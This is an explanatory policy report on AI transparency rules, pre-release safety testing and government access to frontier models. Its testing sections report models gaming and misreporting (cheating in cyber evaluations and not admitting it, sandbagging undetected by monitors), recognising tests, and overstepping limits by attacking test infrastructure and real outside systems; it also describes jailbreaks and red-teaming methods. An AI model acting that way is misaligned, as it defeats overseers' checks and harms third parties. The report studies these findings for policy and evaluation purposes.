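The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. Its fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced many indicators and set a higher bar for several others, so some companies would have lost points without changing anything. There are also signs of a real decline. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still finished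 among the top three.

Open-weight developers scored higher on average than the rest, but the best known of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, were fairly secretive and averaged 30. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. This may be because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

A high score on the Index does not guarantee that a company has met its legal duties. The AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for four of IBM's Granite models or two models from Writer, though both companies are in the Index's top three. The Lab's list is preliminary, and the documents may exist. xAI's summary for one of its voice models has slightly better grades than OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra. The Index and the Lab's project measure different things. Companies that wrote their own reports for the Index scored considerably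 higher, so its results partly reflect how much effort a company put into answering the researchers.

### Has disclosure changed anything?

The clearest effect so far is that companies have published more documents. The EU duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later with only a brief description of its data. Google did much the same with Gemini 3 that November, as Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, still found no proper summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Maynard's *EU AI Act Training Transparency* counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers around mid-2026.

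The AI Office gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported many new summaries. The Lab's list has since grown to 80 summaries found and 46 missing. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are marked as last updated on 30 July and 29 July, respectively. New models account for some of the increase, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines had more effect than the legal duty did during the year it existed without them.

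The Index seems to have had a similar effect for a while. In 2024, companies gave its researchers information they had never published, on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing they had used. The lower participation in 2025 suggests that voluntary openness can fade quickly.

There is little public evidence that anyone has acted on the documents. Neither the Index nor the Dublin list tracks whether a customer changed supplier or a developer added a safeguard after reading one. The Lab also found the summaries very hard to locate, so many of their intended readers may never see them. OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

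The summaries have at least exposed some gaps. In August the AI Accountability Lab noted that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from the training data, although the form has a section on illegal content. After the images Grok produced in January, a regulator would have good reason to ask about the omission. The Lab also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating whether companies' summaries comply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes the Commission as questioning vague disclosures, but neither it nor the Lab mentions a fine.

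Copyright holders have so far sued without much help from these documents. In 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic over the alleged scraping of users' comments, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, a copyright suit brought by authors. The leading developers had not yet published EU summaries. Their later summaries would have been little use to the plaintiffs, because the Lab found none that named a data source then at issue in a lawsuit.

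### The developers' case for withholding details

xAI has made the competitive argument in a lawsuit against AB 2013. The company argues that its training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On appeal it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. That is plausible. If a competitor learned that a particular medical archive had improved Grok's answers, it could try to license the same archive. xAI also objects that the law violates its freedom of speech and is too vague.

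In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Its trade-secret claim was too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. California also argues that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

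Hattingh points out in a commentary on the case that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their California summaries. This shows that a company can publish one without obvious damage to its business. It is weaker evidence that more detailed disclosure would do no harm, because OpenAI's summary names only broad groups of data. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

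The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California and argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that are becoming part of everyday life online. The EU form partly avoids the competitive problem by not asking companies for the exact mix of data or the amount they took from each domain. A rival would learn which sites a company had used most, but not which ones had improved the model.

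Companies have another reason not to name their datasets, which is that doing so could give plaintiffs evidence. In the EU, the risk of a lawsuit is a poor excuse for leaving an entry blank, because one of the summary's stated purposes is to help people enforce their rights. However, the AI Office will not check whether a company used a particular work, and leaves that to courts and mediators.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold details of tests and safeguards than details of training data. If a company published the exact wording that got past a safeguard, attackers could copy it. But the company can publish how often such attempts succeeded and give the wording to regulators in confidence. SB 53 allows companies to remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must tell readers what kind of information they removed and why, as far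 as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Some critics also doubt that full disclosure is possible. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) makes this case against a separate bill that would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. This information often does not exist, since most web pages carry no reliable record of who owns the content. That is a serious objection to requiring a list of works, but AB 2013 and the EU form don't require one. A list of domains is much easier to produce, because a crawler needs a page's address to fetch it, and any company that kept its records can extract the domains from them.

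## Testing a model before release

The results in a system card are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. Before testing, the developer lists the dangers and decides which results would require more safeguards or stop the release. It then builds and runs the tests, decides what to do and records its reasons.

The Canadian company in the earlier example would have to do this in the EU. The most detailed instructions are in the safety chapter of the EU model code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover. Many large developers had already promised such frameworks at the 2024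 summit in Seoul. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example, and the company applied it to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Naming the dangers

| | EU model code | SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; others the company identifies | Expert-level help with such weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research |
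| Thresholds | The company sets them, and they must be measurable | The company sets and publishes them | "High" and "Critical" levels for each danger |
| When the company must hold back | When it judges the risk unacceptable | When its own framework requires it | At High, until safeguards are sufficient for release; at Critical, during development too |
| Record | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary at release | Internal reports and published results |

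Definitions of serious harm differ widely. California's SB 53 covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would therefore meet SB 53's definition but fall below OpenAI's. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not fit that definition, but the EU code requires companies to assess it.

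The code's four named dangers do not include fake nude images like those Grok produced, but companies must consider such images when they look for further risks, because the code lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples. However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that fake nudes do not qualify because older, weaker tools can also make them, and leave them out of its tests.

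For each danger, the company then writes scenarios describing who might cause the harm and how. A scenario in which a student tries to grow a known pathogen requires different tests from one in which a state-funded laboratory designs a new pathogen.

### Setting the threshold in advance

A company that chooses a threshold only after testing can easily explain away a bad result, especially if it has already announced a release date. The EU code therefore requires companies to define tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people get around.

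A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help that would let a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The fixed year matters because if each model were compared only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could make novices far more dangerous without any model crossing the threshold. A model reaches the Critical level if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

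Developers still have to turn descriptions like these into test scores. OpenAI chooses "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a given level. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the framework contains hardly anything about the tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the framework alone what score would delay a release. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because a company can set a lenient threshold and comply with the law by following it.

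Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models are safe, which avoids tying a company to a test that may be out of date within months. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, so it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents.

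### Four kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. A tester asks the model hundreds of questions, and software scores the answers. OpenAI's biological questions cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include fixing problems in the laboratory. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not whether a beginner could follow its advice in a laboratory.

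In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and must complete many steps by itself. Cybersecurity tests often require the model to find a string of characters, called a flag, hidden in a simulated computer system. Longer versions simulate an entire attack on a network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these longer simulations from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Completing a simulated attack is stronger evidence of danger than answering questions about hacking correctly, though a simulated network may lack the defenders and alarms of a real one.

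Red-teaming means attacking the model's safeguards. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or structuring a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. In one set of such tests on cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as planning a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Only one group can use the model. The difference in success between the groups is the uplift.

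These studies come closest to answering the question that matters for weapons, but they are slow and need many volunteers. In an invented example, 10 of 40 people succeed without the model and 16 of 40 succeed with it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +35 points. The model might be no help, or it might more than double a beginner's chances, and a company that reported only "no statistically significant uplift" would hide the second possibility.

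OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. It adds slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, if its internal safety group asks for more evidence. Reserving the slower work for these cases saves time, but experts may never examine a danger that the automated tests miss.

### Getting the model's best performance

A model can fail a test because the tester gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Getting the model's best performance is called elicitation. The EU code requires testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and to give it the tools it will have in real products. Testers may write better prompts, allow more computing time or train the model further on the task.

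Testers also need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Otherwise they may mistake a refusal for inability, and an attacker who gets past the refusal will still be able to use the ability. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. If a company plans to publish a model's parameters, it should also test what the model can do after further training, because anyone will be able to do that training.

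Test results depend heavily on how much computing an agent may use. Tests usually cap this amount, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changed both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. A company that tests with a low cap may therefore approve a model that a patient criminal could get much more out of. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

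Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, which is hard to reconcile with frequent releases. Results from an earlier model are a poor substitute. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The code lets a company skip some of the work if a new model is no more capable or risky than one it has already assessed, but the company must at least run quick comparison tests.

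### What a clean result means

If testers try 50 times to make a model give dangerous help and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5.8%, at 95% confidence. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. In a million similar attempts, that rate would mean about 58,000 successes.

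| Runs without a success | Highest true rate still plausible | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the rate, and the true rate may well be zero. Most uses of a chatbot also have nothing to do with weapons. If only 100 of a million uses were dangerous attempts, the upper limit would be about six successes. Six successes could be catastrophic if they involved a pathogen, though trivial if they involved spam email.

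The calculation also assumes that real attempts resemble the tests. The success rate can jump once somebody finds a jailbreak that works for many requests and posts it online. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Fifty failed attempts by testers who did not know the technique would be weak evidence of how often attackers who knew it would succeed.

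Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's test. If an attacker tried ten such requests and each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be over 99%. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, since a model that refuses one request may refuse similar ones. An attacker who gets past the refusal must also evade OpenAI's separate software for detecting misuse, and OpenAI can act against suspicious accounts.

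Whether to report one attempt or many depends on the danger. A hacker can check at once whether an attack program works, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries may be good enough. Someone growing a pathogen can't easily check a hundred different sets of instructions, so the reliability of a single answer matters more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, reports that tests on weapons have used "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 30% of the time would have a pass@5 rate of about 83% if its attempts were independent, so readers can't compare two scores without knowing how many attempts each allowed.

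### Leaked questions

The EU code expects companies to keep test questions out of the training data, but this is difficult once a test is public.

OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had already encountered the material, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

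The second test is much better evidence than the first, but it has only 20 flaws. Each one counts for five percentage points, and a model that failed on all 20 could still have a true success rate of about 14%. New questions also lose their value as soon as the developer publishes them, so it has to keep writing more or keep some secret. Secrecy makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### Models that recognise a test

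Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model may therefore behave better during a test than it would with customers. It may also deliberately underperform to make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, which researchers call sandbagging.

Disguising a test is hard. In April 2026, AISI placed an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research activity.

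Companies often look for sandbagging by reading the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. This method has become less reliable, at least for Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed the model to underperform and avoid detection, it did so without the monitors noticing. Because the model was following instructions, the result shows that it can sandbag undetected, not that it is inclined to. But reading the reasoning could also miss sandbagging that arose without instructions.

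Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding a method that overcomes it, or the company can assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's true ability. The company will only make that assumption if someone suspects sandbagging. Otherwise, it will accept the low score as accurate.

### Models that cheat

Cheating can push scores in the opposite direction. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines it as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI does not assume that the model intends to deceive. A model told to find a flag by attacking one simulated computer might search the internet for the answer or attack the software that runs the test.

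AISI ran cybersecurity tests on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs for each, and found that all five tried to cheat, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The sampling error on the highest figure is about three percentage points either way, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little. AISI searched the records of the runs with another AI model, which may have missed some cases of cheating, so the true rates could be higher.

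More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI thinks that the details of training matter as well as ability, which would give developers a way to reduce the problem. Asking the models whether they had cheated was not reliable, because they did not always admit it. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

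The practical remedy for cheating is to read the test records, as AISI staff do manually before publishing scores. To their knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated a published result. A company rushing towards a release may not have time for this review. Cheating also seriously affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

### Deciding and keeping a record

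Once it has the results, the company decides whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards or wait. Under the EU code, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing for the safety margin. The more the decision relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test it, including against deliberate attacks. A company that relies on a filter to stop a released model from sharing dangerous biological knowledge must therefore put most of its testing effort into attacking the filter.

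The company makes this judgement about its own product. To limit the conflict of interest, the code recommends that a senior manager who does not run research or product development monitor the risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide and can reject it. A board committee oversees the leaders.

Competition can also affect the decision. OpenAI's framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Those conditions are sensible, but the rival could use the same reasoning to weaken its own safeguards further.

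The EU code's record of the decision is more demanding than a typical system card. It must give all the relevant results, explain how the testers elicited them and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show only flattering examples. The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The AI Office does not approve the model in advance, since it normally receives the report by the day of release, and sometimes up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version.

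Developers have to update their reports as tests change. On 22 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the model's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as intended. It added the new results in an appendix. Under the EU code, a company must update its report if better test methods or new incidents cast serious doubt on its reasoning.

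### How tests changed the release of Astra

Astra is the clearest case of a test result changing a company's plans. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

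On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. The tests were one reason for the pause, which also followed an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with new safeguards and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

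It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The 2025 text required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. By the August post, it had tightened its security and monitoring but was still promising a revision. Its September announcement describes the safeguards and concludes that they sufficiently reduce the risk, but does not give a failure rate that would have prevented the release. The tests clearly changed the timing and form of the release, but they did not give outsiders a way to check the final decision.

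Astra also shows why testing only before public release can be too late. A model that can break into well-protected systems may cause damage while the developer is still training it or using it internally. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. The EU code calls for lighter tests throughout development, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

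### Do the results predict harm?

There is little evidence that test results predict harm after release. This is partly because companies add safeguards when a result is worrying. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the danger may have been smaller than the test suggested, or nobody may have attempted an attack. A clearer comparison would require releasing similar models with and without safeguards, which would be too dangerous with a model that can help make a pathogen.

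Simulations are also an imperfect guide to real conditions. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British government bodies DSIT and NCSC, argues that in cyber defence, tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of the real world. A model might attack a simulated network successfully but fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion. It might also do better in the real world, where it can trick an employee into giving it a password.

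Tests of the same model can suggest opposite conclusions about its safety. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very difficult or impossible hacking tasks, with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI found that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results may be correct, because the situations were different, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's result would have expected Astra to be safer in AISI's simulations too.

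There is some evidence that bad behaviour in tests is a useful warning. In a study of cheating, AISI warned that models might attack systems they had no permission to touch. A week after the study appeared, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. The behaviour was therefore not confined to simulated targets, though an incident during testing does not show what customers would experience.

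Expert opinion is more favourable than the direct evidence. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce that risk. The survey recorded informed expectations and did not measure whether any audit had prevented harm.

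### Can a test show that a model is safe?

Critics of relying on tests argue, with good reason, that one genuine success proves a model can do something dangerous, but a model's failure may only show that the tester did not find the right method. Repeating the test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if every run uses the same weak prompt or if the model recognises the test each time. In its policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot guarantee it will always meet its own standard for misaligned models, since they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

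Cheating complicates even the first half of that argument, because a model that found a flag by looking up the answer has not shown that it can break into the system. Testers have to check how a model succeeded before treating the success as proof of danger. Cheating is still a warning about the model's behaviour.

The case for testing is that a company has to decide whether to release a model even if it has no proof either way. Without the August tests, OpenAI would have had less reason to hold Astra back while it strengthened the safeguards. Tests are also useful for comparisons. If the tests were the same, the difference between 59% and 91.5% is a good reason to prefer the newer safeguards, though neither figure shows that a model is safe from jailbreaks. Even an imperfect test can be worth running, because a false alarm delays a release by some weeks, while a missed danger could kill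 people.

This argument is convincing as long as companies treat bad and clean results differently. OpenAI did so in December 2025, when it said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. The main danger is that a company will remove other protections because of a clean result. The Canadian company would still need its filters and its monitoring of suspicious accounts even if it got no dangerous answers in 50 runs. If it got one, and the records showed that the model had not cheated, it should delay the release until it had fixed the problem and tested again.

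## Giving governments and outside testers access before release

A developer normally decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, and the EU's AI Office often receives the test report only on release day. Some governments want to see the model earlier. Institutes in Britain and the United States test models that companies give them voluntarily. In June 2026 the US government created a second scheme, for models with advanced hacking abilities, and let the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decide which models the scheme covers. China requires companies to pass an assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public.

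| | UK and US institutes | US order of June 2026 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The institute and the developer agree on a test | The developer offers a model, and the NSA's director decides whether it is covered | The developer must apply |
| What access | Early versions, often with weaker safeguards | The model, before any outside partner has it | The developer's own test report and questions; officials also question the model |
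| How long | As agreed | Up to 30 days | No deadline in the rules |
| Who sees the result | The developer and the government, sometimes the public | The government, which shares it "as appropriate" | The regulator; the public sees a list of approved services |
| Who can say no | The developer | On paper, only the developer | The regulator |

### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

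AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. In April 2024 it agreed to work with its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. On 19 November 2024, AISI published the two institutes' joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The institutes had tested the model's skills in biology, hacking and software development, and tried publicly known jailbreaks, most of which worked.

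The arrangements have since grown. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and AISI began its own partnership with Microsoft the same day. Under the American agreements, developers give CAISI models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The announcement does not give CAISI a minimum period of access or the power to delay a release.

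AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the fullest public record of results, drawing on tests of more than 30 systems up to October 2025. AISI found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system whose safeguards it tested, but these attacks became much harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes and a published technique to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours and a new technique for another leading system released six months later.

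That comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended kinds of request. Basic jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems. More capable models were not reliably better protected, since ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. Needing seven hours of expert work would not stop a well-funded group, but a novice would probably need far longer, and the company might notice the attempts.

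AISI also tested how much models help non-experts write a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, which is easier than carrying one out. Those using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of success of people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), that would mean success for about 34% of the group with AI.

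Some findings led directly to repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to the product but found the flaws after its launch, which is a good reason to continue testing after release.

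Giving models to outsiders also creates risks. In AISI's own testing incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real targets. In October, AISI published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A government institute that asks for models without safeguards needs better containment than an ordinary software tester.

British law does not oblige developers to give AISI access, so AISI depends on their cooperation. That is unlikely to change soon. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come first.

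### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the American order on 2 June 2026. Its text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies build a classified set of tests for hacking abilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
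3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so a company that gives its partners two weeks with the model could need about six weeks between handing it to the government and releasing it to the public. The order's tests cover only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements.

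Participation is voluntary, and the order says this part of it cannot be used to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It also warns that a central store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

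### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used means other than the order to force two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

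On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

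The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers very little they could not already get. The government has not published its reasoning, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the report showed.

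The dispute arose despite earlier outside testing. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But there was no agreement on how serious a narrower jailbreak had to be before the government should step in. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer.

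The company then trained a new classifier, an automated filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both to be extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. A voluntary scheme would not normally end in government approval, but CyberScoop reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

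Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies are drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much the user gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on gain over existing tools. It might score higher on ease of use, because it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The scale would give officials and companies a shared way to describe such cases, but somebody would still have to decide which score justifies a withdrawal.

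### The limited start of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it instead offered the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

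The delay was short, but the request came two weeks after the government had switched off a competitor's models. The request was voluntary, so OpenAI could legally have refused, though it would have risked similar treatment. The published record doesn't show whether the government threatened this, what officials learned in those 12 days, or whether the extra time led to any change in the model.

### The unpublished framework

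The agencies finished the order's voluntary framework by the August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration showed the framework to selected companies but has not published it. Companies can submit closed models, whose parameters they keep private, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* adds that the text explicitly does not restrict open models after release.

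Attempts to obtain the document have mostly failed. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. In early November a White House office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

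The secrecy causes practical problems. Smaller and open-source developers were generally not invited to the preview, so they may not know whether the government would expect to see their models. Outsiders also don't know whether a company that submits a model may share it with another government at the same time, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. If sharing is not allowed, AISI could lose access to American models shortly before release, when its findings would be most useful.

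The results may be secret as well. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. AISI did publish a joint assessment with CAISI in July, but it covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

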